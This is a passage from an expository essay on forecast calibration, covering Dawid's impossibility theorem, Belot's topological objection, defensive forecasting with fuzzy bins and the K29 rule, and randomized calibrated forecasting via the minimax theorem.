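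Dawid found this hard to accept, since no realistic forecaster is certain of her own calibration. Cromwell's rule, named by Dennis Lindley, says that anything possible should get a positive probability. The rule needs exceptions, because a dart has zero probability of hitting any exact point on a board. But Dawid wanted to exempt only events that one can reasonably ignore, and he did not think miscalibration was one of them. He suggested that a forecaster should treat her prior like a computer program for medical diagnosis, and modify or replace it when its predictions clash with the results. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve her calibration.

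Kadane replied that the prior already specifies how to respond to every possible record, including a bad one, so he saw no reason to change anything afterwards. A forecaster who plans from the start to say 20% after such a record is coherent, but has a different prior. In practice, though, nobody can specify a complete prior. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, calculates that 30 days of wet or dry weather would require more than a billion numbers. Real priors are rough approximations, and a bad record is a good reason to doubt them, so the incoherence that worried Dawid may be no worse than correcting a mistake.

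Real forecasters also learn things that no protocol lists in advance, such as reports from weather stations around the world. Vovk proves that coherence over time then constrains forecasts very little, because as long as no forecast rules anything out, any series of forecasts could have come from a coherent forecaster who was receiving extra information. He therefore prefers to test forecasters by betting. In his game, Sceptic buys tickets on the weather of all the remaining days and can resell them the next day at the forecaster's new prices.

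Dawid's interest in the subject came from meetings between statisticians and doctors at the Royal College of Physicians. He later tried to combine subjective probability with Karl Popper's idea that scientific theories must be open to refutation, as he explains in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004). On this view, observation refutes a probabilistic theory if the theory gives probability one to an event specified in advance and the event doesn't happen. When asked in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023) whether this was practical, he called it "completely unachievable" and said he hadn't really meant a probability of exactly one.

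### How common is failure?

Oakes showed that no prior is calibrated on every sequence, so choosing a different prior does not remove the puzzle. Every prior fails on some sequences, but the forecaster who holds it thinks they are negligible. On Dawid's sequence, she gives each day's outcome a probability of at most 0.5, so she gives the first T days a probability of at most 1 in 2^T. Laplace's forecaster gives the first ten days of the alternating sequence a probability of 1 in 2,772, and the first hundred days about 1 in 10³¹.

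Schervish showed in 1985 that there are uncountably many sequences on which every computable rule fails to be calibrated, and he concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid replied that every Bayesian with a computable rule assigns the set of these sequences probability zero. This follows from Dawid's theorem, because the Bayesian's own rule also fails on them.

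An uncountable set can have probability zero. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* mentions the sequences made of matching pairs, which here means that days 1 and 2 have the same weather, as do days 3 and 4, and so on. There are as many of these as there are sequences altogether, since the first day of each pair can be anything. But if a fair coin decides the weather, the probability that the first n pairs all match is 1 in 2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

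In 2013 Belot answered Dawid with a notion of size that doesn't involve probability. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to a longer finite record that no sequence in the set begins with. The matching pairs are nowhere dense, because one pair that doesn't match rules them all out. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. For example, the sequences in which it eventually stops raining forever form a meagre set. For each day N, the sequences with no rain after day N are nowhere dense, because a single later wet day excludes them. Topologists treat meagre sets as negligible, and call a property typical if the sequences without it form a meagre set.

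Belot proved that for any deterministic rule, the sequences on which it is calibrated in the low and high bins form a meagre set, so failure is typical in the topological sense.

### Belot's game

The proof uses the Banach–Mazur game, in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns adding finitely many days. Player 1 wins if the sequence belongs to a given set; otherwise Player 2 wins. John Oxtoby proved in 1957 that the set is meagre exactly when Player 2 has a winning strategy. Here the set consists of the sequences on which the forecasting rule is calibrated in both bins, and Player 2 wins as follows.

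1. Player 1 adds any weather he likes. He may choose outcomes that make the rule look well calibrated.
2. Player 2 adds days by Dawid's recipe, with rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and dry weather otherwise.
3. She stops when the average error in one of the bins is at least 0.25 away from zero.
4. Player 1 may repair the damage on his next turn, but Player 2 then repeats steps 2 and 3.

Player 2 needs to add at most three times as many days as the record already contains to bring the average error in at least one bin to 0.25 or more. After 100 days, for example, 300 more are enough. At least one bin then holds at least three of her days for every old one. Each of her days adds an error of at least 0.5 in one direction, while each old day cancels at most 0.5, so the average error in that bin is at least (3 × 0.5 − 0.5)/4 = 0.25. Since she gets infinitely many turns, the average error in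 at least one bin is 0.25 or more infinitely often, so it can't tend to zero.

There are only countably many computable rules, and a union of countably many meagre sets is meagre. A typical sequence therefore makes every computable rule fail, which strengthens Schervish's result.

### Negligible in one sense, typical in another

The sequences on which a forecaster is miscalibrated are thus negligible under her prior but topologically typical. The same contrast arises even for a fair coin, where the sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to 1/2 have probability one but form a meagre set.

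In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues use this against Belot. They show that in a typical sequence the frequency of rain keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Player 2 could force this in the game. After any 100 days, she can add 9,900 dry days to bring the frequency down to 1% or less, and then 990,000 wet days to raise it to at least 99%. A forecaster who gave every meagre set probability zero would have to be certain that the weather will swing like this forever, and no evidence could change her mind. They therefore reject topology as a standard of modesty, and it seems a poor guide to what the weather will do. But a Bayesian's certainty that she will be calibrated still rests only on her prior.

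The philosopher Brian Skyrms, whom Zaffora Blando quotes, thought it inappropriate for a Bayesian to ask why the real sequence should not be one of those with probability zero. The probabilities are her own degrees of belief, so she already believes that it isn't. This answer is consistent, but Kadane's believer in wet odd days could give it too. Belot objects to the idea that rationality requires such certainty, even from someone who knows that success is topologically rare.

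Another worry is that the prior might fail on an arbitrary set of sequences of probability zero. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, address this worry for a related theorem about a Bayesian who estimates some quantity from more and more data. In the cases they study, her estimates converge to the truth on exactly those sequences that are algorithmically random for her prior. Roughly, these are the sequences that pass every statistical test of a certain computable kind implied by the prior. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) treats these sequences as one way of making a Bayesian's inductive assumptions precise. The set of failures is therefore not arbitrary, although it still depends on the prior.

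Most later replies concern a broader argument in Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity*, about learning whether a hypothesis is true. Take the hypothesis that after some day it will never rain again. Suppose that, after any record, some further weather would raise the forecaster's probability for this hypothesis to at least 1/2, and some other weather would lower it below 1/2. Player 2 can alternate between the two, so on typical sequences her probability never settles on either side of 1/2, although she is certain that it will. Zaffora Blando shows that this conflict depends on the question. For several classes of questions whose answers vary almost continuously with the data, learning the answer is typical in both senses, but every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it isn't.

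Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, avoids Belot's conclusion by giving up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of countably many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. A forecaster can then be sure that the chance of rain will one day switch from 10% to 90%, or from 90% to 10%, while giving probability zero to the switch on any particular day. If it has rained on about 10% of days so far, she becomes almost certain that the long-run frequency will be 90%. After the switch, the same reasoning makes her confident of the wrong frequency. Elga counts her as humble because, on his analysis, she allows for ending up wrong. Cisewski and colleagues dispute this because she is always sure that the switch is still to come and that her opinion will turn out right. Gong and colleagues, in *Deceptive Credences*, object that a forecaster who can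 become certain of a falsehood is hardly modest.

### Choosing a prior for the world one expects

Belot sees no special problem for a pragmatic Bayesian, because calibration in the infinite long run has little to do with practical questions. Schervish took a similar view in 1985. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Difference of calibration and forecast with examples*, he wrote that probabilistic induction is meant to revise our uncertainty in light of past events, not to find out eventually what will happen next. He doubted that calibration had any role in this. Lad had gone further in *The calibration question* (1984), calling limiting frequencies irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any event.

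A pragmatic forecaster chooses a prior for the weather she expects and accepts that she may fail on other sequences. Dawid showed that if the weather follows one of the distributions in her model, and her prior leaves none of them out, then under mild conditions her forecasts approach the true probabilities. She is also calibrated with probability one under the true distribution, as well as under her own prior. For Laplace's forecaster, this result covers every climate in which days are independent and the chance of rain is constant.

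The choice of prior also matters less in the long run if the forecasts pass enough tests. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that two forecasters who use the same information and are both calibrated on every computable selection of days must eventually agree. If one's forecast exceeded the other's by at least 0.1 infinitely often, a judge could check just those days. Their average forecasts on those days would differ by at least 0.1, so the frequency of rain could not match both.

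A forecaster can also widen her prior. Suppose she gives 99% to Laplace's prior and 1% to the hypothesis that dry and wet days alternate forever, starting with a dry one. After ten alternating days, the probability of alternation rises to about 97%, and she gives rain on day 11 a chance of less than 2%. If the pattern breaks, she goes back to Laplace's rule. She is now calibrated with probability one whether the days alternate or are independent with a constant chance of rain, and she gives up very little for the extra protection. But every prior has its own Dawid sequence, including this one and any she could form by adding more hypotheses.

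## Continuity: tests that cannot separate nearly equal forecasts

Sceptic's doubling strategy against Dawid's sequence relies on switching abruptly from buying to selling at a forecast of 0.5. Vovk and colleagues showed in 2005 that if the number of tickets he buys instead changes continuously with the forecast, a deterministic forecaster who knows his strategy can stop him from ever making money, whatever the weather does. They call this method defensive forecasting, and it produces calibrated forecasts as long as the judge uses only continuous tests.

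### A forecast that leaves nothing to win

In this version of the game, Sceptic commits himself first. Each day, before the forecast, he announces a continuous function S(p), which gives the number of tickets he will buy at each possible price p. Negative values mean that he sells. The forecaster then states p, the weather arrives, and his capital changes by

S(p) × (y − p).

She chooses her forecast as follows.

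- If S(p) = 0 for some p, she forecasts that p.
- If S is positive everywhere, she forecasts 1.
- If S is negative everywhere, she forecasts 0.

One of these cases always applies, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. In the first case Sceptic places no bet. In the second he pays 1 each for tickets that pay out at most 1. In the third he gives tickets away and has to pay if it rains. His capital therefore never rises, whether or not it rains.

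The proof makes no assumption about Nature, who may even see the forecast before choosing the weather. Sceptic may change his function every day based on the whole record, and he may go into debt. His only real handicap is that the forecaster knows his function. She must know a strategy to defend against it, but she can defend against many at once if Sceptic divides his money between them.

The proof fails for the doubling strategy because its S is positive below 0.5 and negative from 0.5 on, without ever being zero. Whatever she forecasts, he makes money in one kind of weather. Suppose he instead moves linearly from buying 1.96 tickets at a forecast of 0.49 to selling 1.96 at 0.51. He then neither buys nor sells at 0.5, so she forecasts 0.5 and he wins nothing.

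Some jumps are harmless. A forecast of 1 is safe whenever S(1) is zero or positive, and a forecast of 0 is safe whenever S(0) is zero or negative, whatever S does in between. Perdomo and Recht's survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) checks these two endpoints first and looks for a zero of S only if neither is safe. A jump can therefore hurt the forecaster only if Sceptic buys at a price of 0 and sells at a price of 1, as a sensible gambler would.

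### Fuzzy bins

To turn this result into a forecasting method, a forecaster picks a property that good forecasts should have, finds a continuous strategy that makes Sceptic rich whenever the property fails, and forecasts so that Sceptic doesn't get rich. The property then holds on every sequence.

The simplest property is that the average of y − p tends to zero over all days together. Sceptic tests it with one account that buys and one that sells. Neither account's bets depend on p, so S is the same at every forecast and the forecaster always says 0 or 1. When Sceptic bets very small fractions of his capital, she says 1 if it has rained more often than her forecasts implied and 0 if less often. Vovk and colleagues remark that the forecaster "fulfils his task too well". This is the rule that repeats yesterday's weather, which passes the test with a single bin but is otherwise useless.

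Calibration needs several bins with soft edges, called fuzzy bins. Each is a function I(p) that equals 1 at the centre of the bin and falls continuously to 0 on either side. For example, eleven triangular bins could be centred at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, each falling to 0 at a distance of 0.1 from its centre. A forecast of 0.32 then counts 0.8 in the bin at 0.3 and 0.2 in the bin at 0.4, and the weights of any forecast add up to 1.

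For each bin Sceptic opens a buying account, which buys ε × I(p) tickets for every unit of money it holds, and a selling account, which sells at the same rate. The calculation that proved the law of large numbers for a single bin goes through with the weights included. If the buying account never multiplies its money by more than C, then

weighted average of (y − p) in the bin ≤ ε + ln C / (ε × n),

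where n is the total weight in the bin. The selling account gives the same bound in the other direction.

With eleven bins there are 22 accounts, each starting with 1/22 of the money. Their combined S is continuous, so the forecaster can keep the total from exceeding 1, which means no account can grow more than 22-fold. If ε = 0.05, a bin with a total weight of 10,000 has an average error of at most 0.05 + 3.09/500, or about 0.056, for every possible sequence of weather.

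### The K29 rule

The forecaster can simplify the bookkeeping by letting ε become very small. For each bin j, let E(j) be its running error, the sum of I(p) × (y − p) over all past days. For small ε, the buying account of bin j has multiplied its money by about 1 + ε × E(j) and the selling account by about 1 − ε × E(j). Most of their bets cancel, and what remains is proportional to I(p) × E(j). Adding up the bins and dropping the constant factor gives

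S(p) = sum over bins j of I(p) × E(j),

where I(p) is the weight of p in bin j. The forecaster looks for a p at which S is zero. If there is none, she says 1 when S is positive and 0 when it is negative.

This rule has a short proof of its own. Keep track of the sum of the squares of all the running errors. When a new day adds I(p) × (y − p) to each E(j), the sum of squares changes by

2 × (y − p) × S(p) + (y − p)² × (sum over bins of I(p)²).

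The first term is never positive, because of how the forecaster chose p. The second is at most 1, because the weights add up to 1. After T days the sum of squares is therefore at most T, so no bin's running error can exceed √T. With the eleven triangular bins and 10,000 days, each bin's error is at most 100. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the eleven errors add up to at most 332, or 0.033 per day.

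Andrei Kolmogorov expanded a square in the same way in 1929 to prove the weak law of large numbers, and the rule is called K29 after that proof. In his proof, the cross terms average out to zero because each new error is uncorrelated with the past. Perdomo and Recht find it remarkable that a forecaster can get the same effect just by choosing the right numbers, even if the weather isn't random. Vovk calls the guarantee somewhat better than what the true probabilities would give, since someone who knew them could still have bad luck.

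S can also be written as a sum over past days instead of bins:

S(p) = sum over past days i of K(p, pᵢ) × (yᵢ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ and yᵢ are the forecast and outcome of day i, and K, called a kernel, measures how much two forecasts share the same bins. Vovk and colleagues use a large number of bell-shaped bins with standard deviation σ, for which K(p, pᵢ) is proportional to

exp(−(p − pᵢ)² / (4σ²)).

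With σ = 0.01, a past error counts in full at the forecast where it occurred, 37% as much at a forecast 0.02 away, and 0.2% as much at one 0.05 away. S is zero at a forecast when the past errors around it, weighted this way, cancel.

The first few days are easy to work out by hand with wider bins, say σ = 0.1. On day 1 there are no past errors, so S is zero everywhere and the forecaster may say anything. She says 0.5 and it rains, an error of +0.5. On day 2, S is positive everywhere, so she says 1. It stays dry, an error of −1. On day 3,

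S(p) = 0.5 × exp(−(p − 0.5)² / 0.04) − exp(−(p − 1)² / 0.04).

Setting this to zero and taking logarithms gives p = 0.75 − 0.04 × ln 2, or about 0.722.

A computer can find the zero by bisection. S is positive at 0.5, so the program keeps the interval from 0.5 to 1. S is negative at 0.75, so the program narrows the interval to 0.5 to 0.75, and so on. After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.001 wide. If S has no zero, the same procedure converges to 1 or 0. Perdomo and Recht note that an approximate zero is enough for the guarantee, provided the approximation improves as the record grows.

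A forecast of 0.722 after one wet day and one dry day shows no special insight into the weather. In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) say "backcasting" would be a better word than "forecasting" for such methods, because they only balance past errors.

### How K29 behaves on ordinary data

Vovk and colleagues compared K29 (σ = 0.01) with Laplace's rule on 1,000 random bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The two methods gave almost indistinguishable forecasts. The researchers then extended the sequence with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones.

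During the zeros, the K29 forecasts fell fairly quickly. Laplace's rule averages over the whole record, so it would still give about 25% by the end of the zeros and only about 50% by the end of the ones. When the ones began, K29 moved towards 1 but slowed around 0.5. Vovk and colleagues compare this to expecting the original coin tosses to come back. A more mechanical explanation is that the forecasts had passed 0.5 on their way down, and the zeros that arrived then left errors there. The ones presumably had to cancel those errors before the zero of S could move on.

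K29 adapts faster than Laplace's rule here because it compares errors only among similar forecasts, instead of averaging over the whole record. If a forecast of 0.25 is wrong every day, K29 soon stops making it. But K29 does not detect that the weather has changed, and the proof does not guarantee that its forecasts will adapt quickly.

A forecaster who looks only at her own record can be calibrated even if she ignores a useful barometer. Vovk and colleagues therefore let the kernel depend on the barometer's readings as well, so that a past day counts only if both its forecast and its reading were similar to today's. The errors then cancel among days with similar readings too. Perdomo and Recht add kernels together. If one kernel protects against one family of tests and a second against another, their sum protects against both. Their forecasts are therefore calibrated in the fuzzy sense and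 also have a Brier score close to that of the best linear formula based on the readings, even though that formula can be chosen only in hindsight.

The computation required is modest. With a fixed number of bins, the forecaster stores only one running error per bin. A general kernel requires her to go through all past days whenever she evaluates S, so the work per forecast grows with the length of the record.

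### Against Dawid's sequence

Dawid's construction works against every deterministic rule, including defensive forecasting, so with two sharp bins the average calibration error is still at least 0.5.

With fuzzy bins, by contrast, Dawid's sequence can add only a limited weight to any bin that lies entirely on one side of 0.5. Suppose the forecaster defends herself against the 22 accounts with ε = 0.05. The bin centred at 0.4 contains only forecasts between 0.3 and 0.5, so on Dawid's sequence it rains on every one of those days, with an error of more than 0.5 each time. A full day's weight in this bin therefore multiplies the money in the buying account by at least 1.025. Since no account can grow more than 22-fold, the bin's total weight can never exceed about 125, however long the game goes on. The same limit applies to the nine other bins that lie entirely on one side of 0.5.

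That leaves at most about 1,250 days' worth of weight outside the bin centred at 0.5. A forecast that differs from 0.5 by 0.05 or more puts at least half its weight outside that bin, so she makes at most about 2,500 such forecasts, ever. Vovk and colleagues show that if the fuzzy bins include arbitrarily narrow ones around every point, the forecasts must converge to 0.5. It rains when the forecast is just below 0.5 and stays dry when it is at or just above. About half the days are wet, as forecasts close to 0.5 imply, and the forecasts pass every continuous test.

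*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) gives a simple example. A forecaster says 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, and the weather follows Dawid's recipe, so it alternates between dry and wet. Her average error with sharp bins is 0.5001, about the same as if she said 50% every day and it never rained. The error is practically zero with fuzzy bins of any reasonable width.

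Laplace's rule also passes on its own Dawid sequence if the bins are fuzzy, but it fails on some other sequences. Suppose 1,000 wet days are followed by 1,000 dry ones. Laplace's rule gives 419 forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, and it rains on only two of those days. A fuzzy bin centred at 0.7 shows this as clearly as a sharp one. Continuous tests can therefore still detect poor calibration, and passing them on every sequence requires a better rule than Laplace's.

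### More than two outcomes

If the weather can be sunny, cloudy or rainy, a forecast is three probabilities that add up to 1. Each forecast corresponds to a point in a triangle, and each corner of the triangle gives one kind of weather probability 1. Bisection no longer works, but a safe forecast still exists. Leonid Levin published this result in 1976, in the theory of algorithmic randomness, and others rediscovered the method in 2004 and 2005.

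Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, restates the result as a game. For every forecast, a player called Sceptic announces what he would gain from each kind of weather. His gains must change continuously with the forecast, and his expected gain cannot be positive if the forecast is right. By Levin's theorem, there is a forecast at which he gains nothing, whatever the weather.

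To prove it, we colour a forecast yellow if sun brings Sceptic no gain, grey if cloud brings him none, and blue if rain brings him none. A forecast can have more than one colour. The corner for certain sun must be yellow, because the expected gain there is just the gain from sun. On the edge between sun and rain, the expected gain is an average of the gains from sun and rain, so the two gains can't both be positive. Every point on that edge is therefore yellow or blue. By the same reasoning, every point in the triangle has at least one colour.

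The Knaster-Kuratowski-Mazurkiewicz (KKM) theorem implies that in this situation some point has all three colours, provided each coloured region includes its boundary, which continuity ensures. The forecaster announces this point, and Sceptic cannot win. The same proof works for any finite number of outcomes. With two outcomes, the triangle becomes the interval from 0 to 1. Two closed regions that contain opposite ends and together cover the interval must overlap, which is the intermediate value theorem again.

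Foster and Hart (2021) get a similar result from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a triangle to itself leaves at least one point in place. At each possible forecast, they combine the past errors made at similar forecasts into an arrow. They move each point along its arrow, and if it leaves the triangle, they move it back to the nearest point in the triangle. They then forecast a point that this procedure leaves in place, where the arrow either has length zero or points straight out of the triangle. Since the actual outcome lies in the triangle, the new error cannot add to the old ones, and the proof with the sum of squares works as before.

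These theorems prove that a safe forecast exists but don't give a fast way to find it. Foster and Hart point out that such calibrated forecasts can be used to compute approximate Nash equilibria of games. This links them to PPAD, a class of problems that theorists believe includes some that computers can't solve in polynomial time. Forecasting a single yes-or-no event is much easier than the general case.

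### Weak, smooth and continuous calibration

Theorists have made the idea of calibration with fuzzy bins precise in three ways.

Sham Kakade and Dean Foster introduced weak calibration in 2004. Choose a weight function w(p) between 0 and 1 whose slope never exceeds some limit L, and compute

| sum over all days of w(p) × (y − p) | / T.

A rule is weakly calibrated, for a tolerance ε and a slope limit L, if on every sufficiently long record this number is at most ε for all such weight functions at once. The required length may depend on ε and L but not on the weather.

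Smooth calibration, which Foster and Hart defined in 2018, is closer to how a judge would check a real record. For each day, she compares the average outcome with the average forecast over all days with similar forecasts, giving more weight to days whose forecasts are closer. Then she averages the gaps over all days. Here too the weights have a slope limit, and the average gap must eventually stay below a tolerance.

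Foster and Hart proposed continuous calibration in 2021. The judge uses a system of fuzzy bins whose weights add up to 1 at every forecast, like the eleven triangles. She adds up the absolute errors of all the bins and divides by T. The result must tend to zero for every such system, including those with infinitely many bins.

Ordinary calibration implies weak, smooth and continuous calibration. Weak and smooth calibration are essentially equivalent, although converting one to the other changes the tolerance. Smooth calibration divides each error by the weight near the forecast, which might be very small, but only a small fraction of days can have forecasts in sparsely used regions. Continuous calibration implies the other two for every slope limit and every tolerance. Foster and Hart also construct a single infinite system of bins that is as strict a test as all the others together, so a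 forecaster who is calibrated on it is continuously calibrated. Their 2021 proof is much simpler than their 2018 proof, which uses a sequential form of linear regression, but the 2018 forecasting rule requires storing only a fixed number of recent days. Perdomo and Recht use "smooth calibration" for what Foster and Hart call weak calibration.

The slope limit matters more than continuity. Foster and Hart (2018) imagine a forecaster who says 30.01% on 200 days, 10 of them wet, and 29.99% on another 100 days, 80 of them wet. With sharp bins, her average calibration error is 0.33. But it rained on 90 of the 300 days, exactly 30%, so she is smoothly calibrated. A continuous weight function that rises from 0 at 29.99% to 1 at 30.01%, a slope of 5,000, would still reveal her errors. On any finite record, a steep enough continuous function can separate any two different forecasts, so a continuous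 test is lenient only if the judge sets the slope limit before seeing the record.

A forecaster can insure herself against steeper functions, but she needs a longer record. Perdomo and Recht describe a version of K29, due to Vovk, whose guarantee covers triangular bins of every width. If a bin falls to zero at a distance d from its centre, its total error after T days is at most

√(4T/3) × √(d² + 2/d).

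For d = 0.1 and 10,000 days, the bound is about 520, or 0.052 per day. For d = 0.001 it is more than 5,000, no better than the error on Dawid's sequence, and the forecaster would need a million days to get back to 0.052 per day. As the edges of a bin become vertical, the bound grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

### Is it reasonable to rule out jumps?

In his 2006 talk, Vovk called continuity and randomization two "very natural 'cheats'". He defended continuity with a principle he attributed to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, that computable functions are always continuous. Suppose a program reads a forecast digit by digit to check whether it is below 0.5. If the digits are 0.4999… and continue with nines, the program can never finish, because a later digit smaller than nine would put the forecast below 0.5, while an endless run of nines would make it exactly 0.5. A test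 with a jump at 0.5 is therefore not computable for arbitrary real numbers.

This is correct, but real forecasts have a limited number of digits. If a weather service publishes whole percentages, anyone can tell 49% from 50%, and a judge can use a computable test that treats them differently.

Vovk and colleagues also argue that an observer with limited precision would miss the failure on Dawid's sequence, but this depends on the kind of imprecision. Rounding to whole percentages only moves the jump to the points where the rounded value changes, such as 49.5%. If it rains exactly when the forecast is below 49.5%, defensive forecasts cluster around 49.5%, and the observer sees rain after every forecast that rounds to 49% and none after any that rounds to 50%. The argument works better for an instrument with a small random error, because the observer then can't reliably tell which side of the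 boundary a nearby forecast is on.

A third defence is that classical probability theory does not seem to need discontinuous strategies. Shafer and Vovk had already constructed betting strategies for several of its main laws, and all of them were continuous. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of the theory leads to a continuous strategy. If so, a defensive forecaster could make her forecasts obey any of these laws. Calibration with sharp bins would be the exception, but arguably the bin boundaries come from how the judge sorts the record, not from probability theory.

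An obvious objection is that smooth calibration lowers the standard until the forecaster can meet it. It rained on 80 of the 100 days when she forecast 29.99%, which is ordinarily a poor record, yet she still counts as smoothly calibrated. Foster and Hart reply that the usual calibration score is "overly fastidious", and that the difference hardly matters to people who use the forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above some threshold is nearly indifferent between taking it and leaving it when the forecast is close to that threshold. If she switches gradually from one action to the other, she needs to know only the approximate forecast.

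But this reply depends on her switching gradually. Suppose carrying an umbrella gives her a loss of 1 and getting soaked a loss of 2, so that she should carry one when the chance of rain is at least 50%. On Dawid's sequence with defensive forecasts, she leaves it at home on every wet day and carries it on every dry one. If half the days are wet, her loss averages 1.5 a day, compared with 1 if she had carried it every day, even though the forecasts pass every continuous test. Perdomo and Recht's guarantee for decision-makers excludes her case because it requires the loss that rain adds, given what she does, to change continuously with the forecast, and hers drops from 2 to 0 at the threshold. If she tosses a coin whenever the forecast is very close to 50%, and the weather can't depend on the toss, her expected loss falls back to about 1 a day.

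## Randomization: forecasts Nature cannot foresee

A forecaster who must pass tests with sharp bins cannot use a deterministic rule, but she can randomize her forecasts. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, describe forecasting as a game against Nature, which the forecaster wins if she may randomize and loses otherwise. For any tolerance, such as 0.01, she has a randomized rule whose expected average calibration error ends up within that tolerance for every sequence of weather. She forecasts only values on a fixed grid, and each value has its own sharp bin.

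Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that the technical report on this result came out in 1991, but the article came out only seven years later, after many rejections without review on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

### What Nature knows

Nature knows the forecaster's rule and the whole record, including the forecaster's past random draws, but must choose today's weather without seeing today's draw. Gupta and Ramdas describe this as the usual assumption in the field since 1998.

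Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. To follow Dawid's recipe, Nature would need rain on the 0.49 days and dry weather on the 0.51 days, but it must choose the weather before it knows the result of the toss. Whatever it does, the frequency of rain will be about the same after both forecasts in the long run.

Tossing a coin is not enough by itself, though. If she keeps choosing between 0.49 and 0.51 and it rains every day, her average calibration error is 0.5, as bad as on Dawid's sequence. But here both forecasts are too low, so she can reduce the error by moving up. On Dawid's sequence, forecasts just below 0.5 are too low and those just above are too high, so moving either way doesn't help.

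The result is consistent with the impossibility proof, because every fixed series of random draws still has a bad sequence. If the forecaster took her random numbers from a printed table, anyone with the table could compute her forecasts and construct a Dawid sequence for them. The same is true of a computer's pseudo-random numbers, which follow from a starting value. But different draws have different bad sequences, and under a good randomized rule any one sequence is bad for only a small share of the draws. Nature has to choose one sequence without knowing the draws. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes a similar point from Mark Schervish, that forecasters have more room to look good when Nature tries to discredit more forecasts at once.

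### If Nature had to move first

Hart found a short proof in 1995, during a lecture by Foster in Jerusalem. It begins with an easier problem, in which Nature has to commit to a plan that the forecaster knows. For every possible record, the plan gives a probability of rain the next day, which may be 0, 1 or anything in between. The forecaster announces this probability, rounded to the nearest value on her grid.

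The forecaster needs to round because the probability might be slightly different every day, and errors can't cancel if each forecast is in its own bin.

Hart uses a grid of N forecasts, placed so that every probability is within 1/(2N) of one of them. For N = 10, the forecasts are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. The forecaster's average calibration error has two sources.

- Rounding changes each forecast by at most 1/(2N), so it adds at most 1/(2N) to the average error.
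- Chance makes the number of wet days differ from the number that the plan's probabilities imply. In a bin with n forecasts, the expected difference is at most √n/2. The total is largest when she uses all N bins equally often, and it is then √(NT)/2, or √(N/T)/2 per day.

With ten forecasts and 1,000 days, each source of error contributes at most 0.05, so the expected average error is at most 0.1. In general, N³ days are enough for an expected average error of at most 1/N.

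In the real problem, however, the forecaster must commit to a rule first, and that rule must work against every plan. She has a good reply to each plan, but there may be no single rule that is a good reply to all of them. Hart compares this to every child having a mother without there being one mother of all children.

The order of moves matters in many games. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Whoever moves second, after seeing the other coin, always wins. But a player who tosses her coin and keeps it covered has an even chance, even if her opponent knows that she tossed it. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which extends this idea to every finite game between two players with opposite interests. If a player has a reply to each randomized plan of her opponent that secures a certain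 result on average, she also has a single randomized strategy that secures this result on average against all plans.

The forecasting game is finite once the number of days and the grid are fixed. The forecaster tries to minimize the average calibration error, and Nature tries to maximize it. If the forecaster knows Nature's plan, she can keep the expected error to at most 1/N over N³ days. By the minimax theorem, she therefore has a randomized rule that achieves the same bound without knowing the plan. Nature's plan can be any fixed sequence of weather or any way of reacting to the record. With N = 100 and a million days, the forecaster's expected average error is at most 0.01 on any sequence. By Markov's inequality, the probability that her average error is 0.5 or more is then at most 2%.

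The theorem needs both finiteness and randomization. Matching pennies shows what goes wrong without randomization. Hart's example for finiteness is the game in which the player who names the higher whole number wins. A player who knows the other's number can always name a higher one, but no strategy, even a randomized one, is good against every opponent.

In the strategy that the minimax theorem provides, the forecaster randomly draws a complete deterministic rule before the first day and then follows it. Harold Kuhn published a theorem in 1953 showing that she can get the same results by drawing each day's forecast separately.

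Hart's proof shows that a good rule exists but not how to find it, and a direct search is hopeless. With eleven permitted forecasts, Foster and Vohra's formula gives about 19 million deterministic rules for a three-day game and more than 10¹⁰⁶⁵ for a ten-day game. The forecaster would need to find the right probability of using each one.

### Mixing two neighbouring forecasts

Foster's 1999 paper, *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a practical rule that randomizes only between two nearly equal forecasts. Foster and Hart published an even simpler rule of this kind in 2021.

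Their forecaster uses the grid 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1. For each forecast on the grid, she tracks its past error, the frequency of rain on the days she used it minus the forecast itself. A positive error means the forecast has been too low. A forecast she has never used counts as having an error of 0. Each day she does the following.

1. If some forecast on the grid has a past error of exactly 0, she announces it.
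2. Otherwise, she goes up the grid from 0 until she reaches the first forecast with a negative error. The forecast just below it has a positive error. She draws one of these two at random, choosing the probabilities so that the average past error is zero.

The second step always works because the forecast 0 can't have been too high and the forecast 1 can't have been too low. If neither has an error of 0, the error is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so its sign must change somewhere in between.

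Suppose N = 10 and it has rained on 50% of the days when she said 0.4 but on 20% of the days when she said 0.5. The past errors are +0.1 and −0.3. To make them cancel on average, she gives each forecast a probability proportional to the size of the other's error. She says 0.4 with probability 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 3/4 and 0.5 with probability 1/4. Weighted by these probabilities, the average past error is 3/4 × 0.1 − 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.

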